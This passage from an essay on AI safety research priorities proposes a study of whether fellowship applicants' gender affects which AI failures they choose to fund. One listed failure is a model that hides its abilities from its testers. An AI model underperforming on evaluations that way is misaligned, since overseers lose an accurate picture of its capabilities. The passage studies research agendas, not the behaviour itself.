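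The panel was made up mostly of men and mostly of people from Europe or North America. If background affects which failures people take seriously, it may have affected these ratings, and treating them as the correct agenda would then build that bias into the measurement. The scale also had no category for harm to animals or to AI systems, so it could hardly show that either was neglected.

Other standards have different weaknesses. Incident counts favour failures that people notice and report, and public surveys favour failures in the news. If a failure gets little research compared with its rank on all these standards, it is reasonable to call it neglected. If the standards give different results, the analyst should say which one the claim depends on.

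Researchers' own judgments could also show what the field neglects. Several teams would search the same AI system for failures. The organisers would then remove the teams' names from the results and ask other researchers how much effort each failure deserves. If those researchers give high priority to failures that their own teams never looked for, the field is neglecting something by its own standards. This test doesn't require anyone to agree on the right agenda beforehand, but it would miss failures that researchers still dismiss after seeing them.

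### A study that could count against the hypothesis

A feasible first study would ask fellowship applicants to choose which of ten AI failures should receive a small research grant. One would be a model that hides its abilities from its testers. Another would be a medical chatbot that misses heart attacks in women. Gupta notes that men having a heart attack are more likely to have chest pain, while women are more likely to have fatigue and nausea, so a chatbot that relied on chest pain would miss more women.

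If gender affects which failures people think are important, women should choose the heart attack failure more often than men. Women and men with the same training should choose the hidden abilities failure at about the same rate, because it threatens everyone.

Applicants would answer after applying, and the people selecting fellows would never see the answers, because applicants might otherwise choose whatever they thought mentors wanted. To make the choice matter, the organisers would draw one participant at random and fund that person's choice. They would publish the ten descriptions and the planned analysis before collecting any answers.

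There are enough applicants for this study, but not enough fellows. Among applicants to MATS's cohort 10 who gave their gender, 430 were women and 918 were men. Two cohorts of that size would provide 860 women and 1,836 men. If about 10% of each group chose the heart attack failure, the 95% margin of error on the gap between women and men would be about 2.4 percentage points. If only half of the applicants responded, the study would need four such cohorts or applicants from other fellowships.

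The organisers should decide beforehand how small a gap would count against the hypothesis. Five points is a reasonable limit. If the whole confidence interval lay between −5 and +5, the study would be strong evidence against anything more than a small effect of gender on priorities, because an effect would be especially likely to appear for this failure. If the gap in favour of women were just as large for hidden abilities, among people with the same training, that would count against the narrower claim that gender matters mainly for harms that fall on one gender.

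Even if the gap were exactly five points, an increase from 20% to 30% in women's share of the people making these choices would raise the share of grants for the heart attack failure by only half a point, unless the women also changed the men's minds.

The study should include mentors and grant-makers, since they have more say than applicants over what the field studies. There are too few of them to compare women and men precisely, but it would be worth knowing whether their choices differ greatly from the applicants'.

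Choosing a failure for someone else to study is also easier than spending two years studying it, so the organisers should ask everyone two years later, including the rejected applicants, what they are working on. If women chose the heart attack failure more often but were no more likely than men to study similar failures, background would have affected their priorities without affecting the field's research.
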